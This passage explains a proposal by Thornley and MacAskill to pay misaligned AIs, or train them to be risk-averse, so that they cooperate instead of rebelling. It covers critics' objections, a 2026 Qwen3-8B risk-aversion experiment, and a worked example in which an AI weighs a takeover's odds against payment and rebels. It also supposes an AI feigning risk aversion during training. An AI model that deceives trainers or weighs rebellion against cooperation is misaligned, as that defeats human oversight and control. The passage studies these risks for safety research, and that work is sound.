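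The most basic limit is that no payment works if the AI considers successful rebellion more likely than getting paid. Thornley and MacAskill accept that this may be true of extremely powerful AIs. They hope to make deals with weaker AIs first and pay them to reveal their misalignment or help with safety research.

Critics also argue that a failed takeover by a risk-neutral AI might convince the public of the danger more effectively than a confession that someone paid for, though this would mean accepting some chance that the takeover succeeds. They add that a misaligned AI might only pretend to be risk-averse during training, or might become so cautious that it avoids deals as well. Another objection is that people can pay for good work only if they can recognize it, which is difficult in safety research. Supporters answer that developers could promise bonuses for work that later proves good.

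Developers can train an AI with small gambles, but the choice between cooperation and rebellion involves enormous stakes. Whether the training would carry over is partly an empirical question. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, a 2026 workshop paper that Thornley co-wrote, tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Before training, the model chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", in 2.45% of hypothetical choices with astronomical stakes. After low-stakes training, the rate was about 65% with ordinary fine-tuning on examples and 46% with a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and the best result was 67%.

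This is a large change, given that the stakes in training and testing differed by up to 98 orders of magnitude. But the model still chose the risky option about a third of the time, which is far too often for a safeguard. The test also used written questions and a small model with nothing of its own to gain, so it provides little evidence of what a capable, misaligned AI would do. The risk aversion partly carried over to choices about lives saved and about money for a user, where people may well want the highest average outcome instead.

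Like other risk-averse objectives, this trained preference isn't an estimation error and doesn't protect against such errors. Once the payment is large enough, the AI in the example compares the probability that its rebellion will succeed with the probability that people will pay. Suppose it considers ten plans for a rebellion that each have a 40% chance of success, and its estimates have independent, normal errors with a standard error of 10 percentage points. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will seem to have about a 55% chance. If the AI trusts that estimate and puts the chance of payment at 51%, it will rebel despite its risk aversion, and a larger payment won't change its decision.
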